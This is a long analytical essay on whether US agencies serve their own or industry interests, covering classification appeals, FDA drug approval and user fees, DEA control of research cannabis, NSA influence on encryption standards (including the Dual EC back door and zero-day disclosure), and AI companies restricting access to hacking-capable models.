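The figures up to 2019 come from an ISCAP presentation (2019), and those for 2024 come from ISOO. In its first 23 years, the panel released at least part of three out of every four documents.

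This does not mean that three-quarters of all secrets are unnecessary. Appellants choose documents they hope to get released, and a small group of experienced researchers dominates the process, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024). Many of the documents are decades old and may have deserved protection when they were new. A release "in part" may also be only a few sentences. The rate also depends heavily on which cases come up. In 2019, the panel upheld the agencies on nearly half of the documents.

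The record is still strong evidence against the agencies. They had normally refused each request twice, and the officials who overruled them mostly came from other departments that keep secrets themselves, so any bias on the panel probably favours secrecy.

*Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) praises the appeals panel's fairness but finds that it has had little effect on some agencies' practices. An agency that loses an appeal faces no penalty and can refuse the next similar request. The National Security Archive, which published the post on its blog, Unredacted, is a private research group that requests many classified records.

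The panel is also slow. It decided 49 appeals in 2010, when 221 were waiting, and 14 in 2024, when about 1,200 were waiting. In 2024 it also closed 44 appeals without a decision and received 34 new ones, so the backlog fell by about 24. At that rate it would take about fifty years to clear. The documents it released that year included records of American involvement in Laos in 1961 that the government had previously withheld in full. An agency can usually keep embarrassing information from the public for a generation, even if it would lose on appeal.

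### Oversight in 2025 and 2026

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) has binding powers over agencies but little capacity to use them. In its 2024 inspections, which it reported to President Trump in August 2025, it visited five agencies and found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents it examined. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the figure mainly measures careless paperwork rather than needless secrecy. ISOO also reviewed nine of the guides that tell staff what to classify and found faults in eight.

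Some agencies had given original classification authority to people who did not use it. At one agency, four officials held this authority, but none had made a classification decision in nearly fifteen years. A White House effort to rewrite the classification rules began in 2022. By the end of 2024, it had produced some ideas for improvement but no new policy.

The Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created in 2000, can recommend that the president release records but can't release them itself. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the board asked for two sets of records about the attacks of September 2001. One is a 7,000-word summary of what intelligence agencies had told presidents about al-Qaeda in the three years before the attacks. The other is a set of seventeen interview transcripts, including those with the president and vice president.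 The commission that investigated the attacks wanted these records made public, but they were still classified more than two decades later.

In September 2026 Harper proposed that Congress define "damage to the national security" in law and fine the leaders of agencies that habitually classify too much. Her plan would also reward staff who successfully challenge a classification, and require agencies to spend an amount equal to 10% of their classification costs on declassification. The fines and rewards would directly address the bias toward secrecy, because officials would then have something to lose by keeping a harmless document secret. But if the fines were too large, officials might release information that could get someone killed, so an independent body would have to decide which classifications were unjustified.

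Releasing secrets can also serve political ends. In July 2026 President Trump said that Bill Pulte, a member of his administration, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*). A former official warned that careless releases could expose hacking tools, damage relations with foreign governments or get people killed. An official with that power could also release files that hurt the president's opponents and keep files that embarrass the president classified. Neither ISOO nor the appeals panel could do much to stop this, because both exist to check agencies on the president's behalf.

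## Drug approval and controlled substances

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes hears from people its refusals hurt, because patients with a fatal disease often know which drug they are waiting for. Officials who keep a harmless document secret seldom hear from the people it would have helped. The FDA also hears from drug companies, whose fees pay for much of its work.

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA agrees that it is safe and effective for a stated use. The company designs and pays for the trials, and the FDA's doctors, statisticians and chemists check the results.

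### Thalidomide and the drug lag

In September 1960 the drug company Merrell asked the FDA to let it sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then allowed a company to sell a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer in her first months at the agency, thought the safety data were poor and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. Merrell contacted the FDA about fifty times to press for a decision. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States, where Merrell had given samples to doctors.

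Frances Kelsey didn't know that thalidomide caused birth defects when she first objected to it. She was still right to object, because the company had not shown that the drug was safe. Reports of nerve damage soon gave her another reason to wait. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works.

The stricter law delayed new drugs. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and popularised the term "drug lag" for the American delay. The FDA did not approve the heart drug propranolol for high blood pressure until 1976, years after British doctors had begun using it that way. Wardell estimated that a related drug, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker took it off general sale in Britain in 1975. A country that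 waits can learn from side effects elsewhere, but its patients go without the good drugs in the meantime.

By 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review an application, and 70% of new medicines won approval abroad first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, reports that about 70% now win approval in the United States first.

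### Who negotiates the fees

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviews and use the money to hire more staff. In fiscal year 2025, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million, and companies also paid annual fees on drugs already on sale. Industry fees have recently covered about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs.

A company pays for the review whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the fees don't reward approval directly. Companies have more influence when the law comes up for renewal every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets deadlines and other performance goals. Reactor owners pay an even larger share of the NRC's budget, but they don't negotiate its goals this way.

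The current law expires on 30 September 2027. The next letter took more than a year to negotiate, according to the law firm Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. The trade group BIO (2026) calls itself "a lead industry negotiator". Patient and consumer groups met with the FDA in a separate series of meetings. In April, officials gave consumer groups an overview of an agreement that was already drafted, and the groups raised concerns about transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to minutes from the FDA (2026). The public could comment on the full letter from August to October.

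The FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027. Congress can change them, but if it passes nothing by the end of September, the FDA loses its authority to collect the fees. That gives legislators a strong reason to accept what the agency and the companies have agreed. A senior FDA official expects the change of control in Congress to make little difference to the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

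The fees helped speed up reviews, mainly by paying for staff. In a 2003 study, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues found that the number of reviewers affected review speed more than the source of the money did. If so, Congress could achieve similar speed by funding reviewers with taxes, which would give the industry less say over the agency's goals.

### Approvals just before the deadline

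The FDA promises to decide on 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority ones within six. For drugs with a new active ingredient, these periods now start after a two-month check that the application is complete, so the deadlines fall 12 and eight months after the company applies. The Chamber reports median approval times of 12 and eight months, which suggests that many approvals come close to the deadline.

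Carpenter, the medical student Evan James Zucker and the physician Jerry Avorn investigated whether this bunching affected safety. Using data on new drugs from 1950 to 2004, they found that after the 1992 law, approvals became concentrated in the weeks before the deadlines, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

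| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of the drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn for safety reasons, an odds ratio of 5.5 would imply a rate of about 10% for those approved just before a deadline. But withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise. Its confidence interval would allow a rate anywhere from 2.6% to 36%.

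FDA staff replied in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where the study had appeared, that some of the study's data were wrong and that the association was no longer statistically significant in the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and maintained that the pattern remained. In 2012 Carpenter and different colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines.

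Rushed reviewers may miss dangers, but difficult drugs may also keep reviewers working until the deadline and cause more problems regardless of when they are approved. The study can't fully separate these explanations. A harmful deadline wouldn't prove capture either, because patients also wanted faster reviews, with good reason. The economist Tomas Philipson and his co-authors estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

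The proposed commitment letter would let the FDA extend a deadline once at its discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). If rushing to meet deadlines causes the problems, this could prevent some of them with little downside.

### The approval of aducanumab

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. When Biogen analysed a fuller set of data, it found that patients on the high dose in one trial declined 22% more slowly than the placebo group, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. High-dose patients in the other trial declined slightly faster than the placebo group.

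Biogen argued that too few patients in the failed trial had received the full dose for long enough. FDA officials and the company then worked together on the data and wrote a joint briefing document for the FDA's outside advisers, although one of the agency's statisticians disagreed with the document's favourable conclusions.

When the advisers met in November 2020, ten said the successful trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, given everything else they had seen. The eleventh was uncertain.

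The FDA approved aducanumab anyway on 7 June 2021 through accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if it changes a laboratory measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The measure was the amount of amyloid in the brain. An FDA official had told the advisers that the agency was not using amyloid that way, so they never voted on the basis for the approval. Three of them resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year.

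In December 2022 the staff of two House committees reported that the approval process was "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, but could not determine the true number because the FDA had not kept full records. The FDA answered that its staff often need to talk to companies and that it had based its decision on the science.

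Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited the damage by deciding in 2022 to pay for aducanumab only for patients in clinical trials. Few people ever took the drug. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling it, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

The FDA had reasons to approve aducanumab besides the agency's closeness to Biogen. Patient groups had campaigned for the drug, no new kind of Alzheimer's treatment had reached the market since 2003, and some FDA scientists sincerely believed in the amyloid theory. A later trial of a similar antibody, lecanemab, gave that belief some support by finding a modest slowing of decline. But that result doesn't justify changing the basis for approval after the advisers had rejected the original one. The FDA's joint work with Biogen makes cultural capture a reasonable suspicion. Still, it would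 be unfair to call the case typical of the agency, because the health department's inspector general reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, including this one.

Accelerated approval also makes mistakes slow to correct. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, which won accelerated approval in 2011. A later trial found no meaningful benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw the approval until 2023.

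### The OxyContin label

In December 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller made by Purdue Pharma. The label said that the tablet's delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Purdue had no study showing this, and users soon learned to crush the tablets and get the whole dose at once. Purdue's sales staff used the sentence to persuade doctors that the drug was less addictive than its rivals. The FDA removed the sentence in 2001, and in 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction.

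Curtis Wright, the FDA medical officer who led the review, left the agency in 1997 and was working for Purdue by the end of 1998. His move is the best-known example of the revolving door at the FDA, but it doesn't prove that he expected a reward when he approved the label. He may have believed the label's claim about addiction, because an earlier slow-release opioid had caused relatively little trouble. Even so, the FDA should not have let Purdue advertise a claim that nobody had tested.

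### Protection without capture

Large drug companies tend to get approval faster than small ones, and the first drug for a disease often gets approved faster than later rivals. In a 2004 article, "Protection without Capture", Carpenter used a mathematical model to show that an honest regulator could produce both patterns, even though they look like entry-barrier capture.

The regulator in his model doesn't know how dangerous a drug is and learns more the longer it waits. An approval is hard to reverse without damaging the regulator's reputation, so the regulator approves a drug only when it is confident enough. It starts out with more confidence in a company it knows well.

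Suppose the FDA approves a drug once it thinks the chance of a serious hidden problem is below 10%, and each round of good evidence halves the odds of such a problem. The FDA's initial estimate is 20% for a familiar company and 40% for a newcomer. After two rounds, the familiar company's odds fall from 1:4 to 1:16, or about 6%. The newcomer's odds fall from 2:3 to 1:6, or about 14%, so it needs a third round. The newcomer waits longer even if the two drugs are identical and the FDA applies the same standard to both.

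The first drug for a disease has an advantage because patients with no treatment press hard for one, and delay does more damage to the FDA's reputation. Once they have a treatment, a second drug is less urgent, so the agency can wait and learn more. Moss and Carpenter conclude that an industry's success, or that of its largest firms, is not enough to infer capture.

The argument doesn't show that the FDA is free of capture. A lenient regulator would also approve familiar companies' drugs quickly, so the test is whether large companies' drugs cause more safety problems after approval than small companies' drugs, as they should if the FDA holds large companies to a lower standard. The FDA's rejection letters would also help, but it kept most of them confidential until it began publishing them in 2025. Carpenter himself has described the FDA's regulation of medical devices, in ProMarket, as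 a case of weak capture.

### Priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced "national priority vouchers", which promised a decision within one or two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. A drug could qualify if it met an important medical need, but it could also qualify if its maker would manufacture it in the United States or make it more affordable. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the FDA awarded 22 vouchers and had approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026, several of them at least eight months sooner than normal.

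Critics suspected the White House of using the vouchers to reward companies that agreed to President Trump's demands on prices. According to Fierce Pharma's *Lawmakers probe FDA's new priority voucher program*, one fertility drug received a voucher the day its maker's agreement with the White House became public. A president may legitimately bargain for cheaper medicine, but a drug's price has no bearing on how long reviewers need to check its safety.

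FDA leaders and their critics also disagreed over who made the decisions. Auchincloss (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Makary that political leaders had made the approvals "almost wholly", and named eight senior officials who reportedly had votes. He complained that the FDA had not published their financial disclosures or any documents on how it chose the drugs. FDA leaders told staff that the agency's drug centres still made the final decisions through their normal processes. Several senior staff had refused to sign off on voucher drugs because they doubted the programme was legal, according to the Associated Press' *House lawmaker raises new concerns over FDA's ultra-fast drug review program* (2026). Richard Pazdur, who had briefly run the main drug centre, said the firewall between political appointees and reviews had been breached (Sutter, 2026, *Commissioner's National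 Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says*).

Makary resigned in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, though the health department says it is continuing. According to *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026), the council of political appointees has gone dormant, and career scientists again control the timetable for the nine remaining drugs.

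The choice of drugs for vouchers gives good reason to suspect political capture, but there is no public evidence that the FDA approved an unsafe drug as a favour. The list of companies that asked for a voucher but didn't get one would be more informative than the list of those that did. The suspicion would be much stronger if companies with White House agreements got vouchers far more often than others with equally promising drugs.

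The FDA still has no permanent commissioner. In November the White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, who had lost support in the Senate over her views on vaccines, abortion drugs and flavoured vapes (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). The next acting commissioner is Sara Brenner, according to Bascom and Cooper (2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). She is one of the eight officials in Auchincloss's letter.

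### The only legal source of research cannabis

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) decides who may make or handle the most tightly controlled drugs, including for research. From 1968 until 2021, the University of Mississippi was the only licensed source of cannabis for American scientists. It grew the plants under a government contract, which the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) ran for most of that time.

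A scientist who wanted to test cannabis as a medicine therefore needed NIDA's cooperation as well as permission from the FDA and the DEA. NIDA's job was to study the harm drugs do. In the 1990s it refused to supply Donald Abrams, a San Francisco doctor who wanted to test whether cannabis helped AIDS patients who were losing weight. He got the cannabis only after redesigning the study to look mainly at safety. Researchers also complained that the university's cannabis was weaker and of poorer quality than what patients were using.

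In 2001 Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied to grow a second supply of marijuana for research. A DEA administrative law judge recommended in 2007 that the agency grant the licence, because the existing supply was inadequate and there was little risk of theft. The DEA's leadership rejected her recommendation in 2009, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013. In 2016 the DEA announced that it would license more growers, but it approved none for almost five years. One applicant sued in 2019 to force a decision.

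The DEA's main defence was a 1961 treaty that requires governments to control the cannabis trade closely. Britain had signed the same treaty, yet in 1998 it licensed a private company, GW Pharmaceuticals, to grow cannabis for research. The company used its plants to develop a treatment for severe childhood epilepsy, and the FDA approved the drug in 2018.

Institutional self-interest explains the University of Mississippi's monopoly better than industry capture does. The DEA would take the blame if research cannabis were sold illegally but would get no credit for a new medicine, and there is little sign that the university brought about its own monopoly. Companies had little reason to pay for trials of a plant they could hardly patent, but the monopoly also helped create the shortage of evidence that the DEA then used to justify strict control. In 2016, on the same day it promised to license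 more growers, the agency refused to loosen the legal restrictions on cannabis, partly because there were too few good studies showing that it worked.

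## Encryption and the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) has to both protect the American government's communications and read foreign governments' messages. Weak encryption makes the second job easier, and the agency has also advised on the codes that banks, companies and private citizens rely on. It is therefore a much more obvious candidate for self-dealing than a regulator of drugs or reactors. The DEA, for example, had no use of its own for the cannabis it rationed.

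Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The NSA's codebreakers want foreigners to use encryption the agency can break, but the staff who protect American communications want encryption that nobody can break. These aims were easy to reconcile when armies and embassies had their own cipher machines. They began to conflict in the 1970s, because an American bank and a foreign ministry could buy the same product. One way to serve both aims was encryption that only the NSA could break, an advantage its officials later called "nobody but us".

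### The 56-bit key

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for a cipher that civilian agencies and businesses could share. It had little expertise in codes, so it asked the NSA to help assess a design from IBM. That design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, with a 56-bit key.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and 56 bits give about 72 quadrillion. According to the NSA's own declassified history, the agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and settled with IBM on 56. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every 56-bit key in about a day. Hardly anyone except a major power's codebreakers would have paid for such a machine. It would have needed 256 days to try every 64-bit key and less than six minutes to try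 every 48-bit one.

Critics also suspected, wrongly in this case, that the NSA had planted a weakness in the cipher's substitution tables, because IBM and the agency kept the reasons for the design secret. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis, which compares how small changes to a message alter the scrambled result. DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, revealed in 1994 that his team had known of the attack twenty years earlier and had built the tables to withstand it. The team kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, which didn't want other countries to learn the technique.

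According to the NSA's history, the agency helped to strengthen the tables. IBM seems to have discovered the attack on its own, so it is hard to say how much credit the NSA deserves, but the agency didn't sabotage them. DES resisted mathematical shortcuts, but anyone who could afford enough computing power could find a key by trying every possibility. This level of security suited an American bank in 1977, but became less adequate as computers became cheaper. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days.

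### Encryption as a munition

Americans could use any encryption within the United States, but until 1996 the government classed most encryption products as munitions, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The NSA reviewed the applications. From 1992 companies could get quick approval for products with 40-bit keys. There are 65,536 times as many possible 56-bit keys as 40-bit ones, so a 40-bit key is much easier to find by trying them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a student in France, broke a 40-bit key from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 computers.

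The agency had a serious argument for these controls. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so strong encryption in popular American products would also protect terrorists and hostile armies who would never have gone looking for it. Collecting foreign intelligence was the NSA's lawful job, and presidents of both parties supported the controls.

But anyone who looked for strong encryption could buy it from suppliers outside the United States. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and his colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. The controls also left a weakness in software. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys once meant for export.

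Outsiders couldn't easily judge whether the intelligence justified these drawbacks. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the question, and thirteen of the sixteen committee members received security clearances. In 1996 the committee recommended loosening the controls gradually. It also concluded that the public could debate encryption policy properly without the classified material, which weakened the claim that critics would agree with the NSA if they knew what it knew.

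Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court. In 1992 he had asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech. A federal judge agreed, and in 1999 an appeals panel ruled for him by two votes to one, because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the case never produced a binding precedent on the controls.

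In 1993 the Clinton administration announced a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a strong cipher designed by the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves. The plan would have given Americans better protection than DES against everyone except their own government. Few people bought the phones, and foreign customers had little reason to want one that the U.S. government could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T found that users could bypass the key-holding feature and still use the strong encryption.

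In 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export controls. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most customers after a single review. Software companies had lobbied hard for this, but so had civil liberties groups, and online shopping needed strong encryption. The end of the controls is therefore poor evidence of industry capture.

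### Why the constants mattered

After 2000 the NSA could no longer count on export licences to keep encryption weak, but it still had influence over standards. Congress had given NIST responsibility for civilian computer security standards in 1987, partly to limit the NSA's role, though NIST still had to consult the NSA and often depended on its mathematicians.

One of the standards they worked on covered random numbers, which computers need to make secret keys. A generator starts with a little true randomness, stores it as a hidden number called the state, and repeatedly calculates a new state and an output. Some outputs are sent openly over the internet and others become keys. Anyone who can work out the state from a public output can predict the later outputs that become keys.

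In 2006 NIST adopted four random number generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC). Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. Dual EC multiplies Q by its internal state, a secret number, to get its output, and multiplies P by the same state to get its next state.

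To see the danger with ordinary numbers, suppose Q is 5 and P is 35, so that P is 7 times Q. If the state is 3, the output is 3 × 5 = 15 and the next state is 3 × 35 = 105. Someone who sees only the 15 but knows the secret number 7 can multiply them to get the next state, 105. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the 7 by dividing 35 by 5, but nobody can do that division on the curve. The person who chose the constants wouldn't need to, because they could have picked the secret number first and used it to calculate one constant from the other.

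Dual EC also throws away 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. Whoever chose the constants could have removed the doubt by deriving Q from a published starting value in a way that anyone could repeat. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) points out that NIST's older standard for digital signatures suggested such a method for its prime numbers.

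### The warnings

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs the standard's history from emails and drafts that the government released after 2013. Daniel Bernstein had also sued over export controls, so he was not a neutral observer, but the documents are fairly clear without his commentary.

In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked Don Johnson of the security company Entrust, a colleague on the project, where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence the public half of a key whose private half was random. He added that someone could have generated Q independently, but that the "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later said he hadn't grasped why this mattered.

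Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the possible back door to the American standards body ANSI in 2005. The NSA replied that it had generated the constants "in a secure, classified way" and that other users could reasonably generate their own. NIST added instructions for doing so but advised against it. Under its rules, products with different constants could not get government certification, so vendors who wanted to sell to the government had to use the NSA's.

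In early 2006 researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that Dual EC's output was not properly random. It was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives, but NIST still adopted it that June. In August 2007 Ferguson and Dan Shumow described the back door at a public conference, and the security expert Bruce Schneier told readers of *Wired* not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence anyone had the secret number, and it kept the standard.

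The NSA also had help spreading Dual EC abroad. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that did not include it. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. ISO adopted a version of the replacement in 2005.

### The 2013 disclosures

In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme whose goals included influencing standards for commercial encryption. The *New York Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly building in a flawed generator.

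*Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) treats the leaks as confirmation that the NSA installed the back door on purpose. That is very probably right, although nobody outside the agency has shown that it kept or used the secret number. The agency chose the constants, stopped a colleague from discussing a safer way to choose them, and had a stated aim of influencing commercial standards, so the case for self-dealing doesn't depend on one memo.

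Richard George, a former technical director on the NSA's defensive side, gave the agency's explanation in 2014. He said the NSA wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to adopt something so ugly and slow, and was happy for others to choose different constants. His account fits the agency's reply to ANSI but is hard to reconcile with the agency paying a company to make Dual EC the default. George also said that no critic had shown the attack working in real life with constants of their own. Bernstein and other researchers had published such a demonstration a month earlier. After swapping in constants whose secret number they knew, they broke a connection made with one version of RSA's software in under three seconds and a connection made with another version in about an hour.

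Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's director of research, conceded in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator as soon as researchers found a possible trapdoor in it.

By then the design had also hurt people the NSA was supposed to protect. Juniper, an American company, used Dual EC with its own constant in equipment that protects corporate and government networks. In 2012 intruders changed that constant in Juniper's code, which could have let them decrypt customers' traffic. They didn't need the NSA's secret number, because Dual EC allowed them to substitute a constant whose secret number they knew. According to *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017), the exploitation lasted until 2015.

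NIST told people to stop using Dual EC in September 2013 and withdrew it from the standard the following year. It also asked a panel of outside experts to review its work. In July 2014 the panel reported that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA. It recommended hiring more cryptographers, working more openly, and making sure that NIST could assess the NSA's advice and reject it. NIST had already used a better method when it replaced DES. It had held an open international competition, which a Belgian design won in 2000 after rival teams had spent years attacking one another's entries.

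The NSA kept both its offensive and defensive roles. In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama proposed making the agency's defensive arm a separate organisation, much as Congress had split the Atomic Energy Commission. In 2016 the NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive directorates, arguing that each side learns from the other. It set up a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019.

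### Who decides which software flaws to keep

The same conflict arises when the government finds a zero-day, a software flaw the maker doesn't know about. Telling the maker protects everyone who uses the software, including foreign targets. Keeping the flaw secret lets the NSA break into those targets' computers but leaves Americans exposed if someone else finds it.

Since 2010 the government has had a formal procedure for choosing, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials from the NSA, the CIA, Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State and Energy, among others, sit on its review board. The NSA also provides the secretariat. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains the steps:

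1. The agency that found the flaw submits it with a recommendation, and the secretariat notifies the others within one business day.
2. The others have five days to say how disclosure or secrecy would affect their work.
3. If they can't agree, the board votes.
4. A decision to disclose gives the agency seven business days to act, while the board reconsiders a decision to keep the flaw every year, or sooner if someone else starts exploiting it.

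Agencies can skip the review for flaws they buy under a non-disclosure agreement or receive from some foreign partners, but they still have to report these flaws to the board's chair. The procedure was also slow to take effect. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that until 2013 the NSA mostly reviewed its discoveries on its own.

The public learned of the process in 2014, when officials denied a report that the NSA had known for years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects websites. The NSA suffered a bigger embarrassment when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked its hacking tools. In May 2017 attackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. The NSA had reportedly used the underlying flaw for more than five years. It had warned Microsoft, which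 released a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

That November the White House published a new charter stating that disclosure is in the national interest in the "vast majority of cases". Rob Joyce, the official who released it, had once run the NSA's main hacking unit. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), he argued that the government needs to keep some flaws secret to catch "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise go unnoticed. That is a fair argument for keeping some, but it doesn't establish how many to keep.

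Officials have claimed that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. The only official count the government had released by early 2025 can't confirm this, because the number of flaws kept is secret. That count, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, gives 39 disclosures for fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The 29 would be 91% of that year's new flaws if the board kept 3 others, but only half if it kept another 29. Even a true figure of 90% could mislead, because one flaw in Windows may matter more than nine in obscure programs.

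The office also doesn't know how many of the 39 flaws were fixed, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden complained to Zero Day that the public can't tell how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who used to work at Microsoft, doubts that the board can judge the risks, since even software makers often don't know where their code has ended up. Apart from the duty to report to Congress, the process is only policy, so a president who wanted to keep more flaws secret could change it without a new law.

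### When other people can find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw is safest when nobody else is likely to find it. In 2017, researchers at RAND studied a private collection of zero-day flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of them in a year. At that rate, a flaw has about a 75% chance of staying undiscovered for five years. If AI raised the yearly rate to 40%, the chance would fall to 8%.

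Jason Healey, a former government cybersecurity strategist, and Michael Daniel think AI has made the current process out of date. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) calls for changes to handle the large number of flaws they expect AI to discover. It also gives the NSA some credit, noting that its own hackers wanted to disclose certain flaws because those flaws were so dangerous. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the same trend from the attackers' side.

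The NSA reportedly uses Claude Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, for offensive operations. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers work inside the agency, according to a report described in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026). Tests of the model have also exposed weaknesses in secret American government systems, according to *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The agency therefore has an interest in who else can use such a model, and it also helps designate AI models for government controls.

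## AI companies that decide who may use their strongest models

The NSA needed NIST and other standards bodies to spread Dual EC. An AI company depends less on others, because it builds its models, uses them, sells them and decides who else may have them. OpenAI and Anthropic took on the role of gatekeeper for hacking tools in 2026, without any law assigning it to them, when their models had become good enough at breaking into computers to be dangerous if misused.

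### From GPT-2 to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but at first released only its smallest version. According to the company's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse on social media. Over nine months it released the three larger versions, watched for misuse and found very little.

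Staged release delays public access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, but gives no lasting control, because anyone can copy the model once the weights are public. A leak can also end the delay early. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service in 2022 before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days later.

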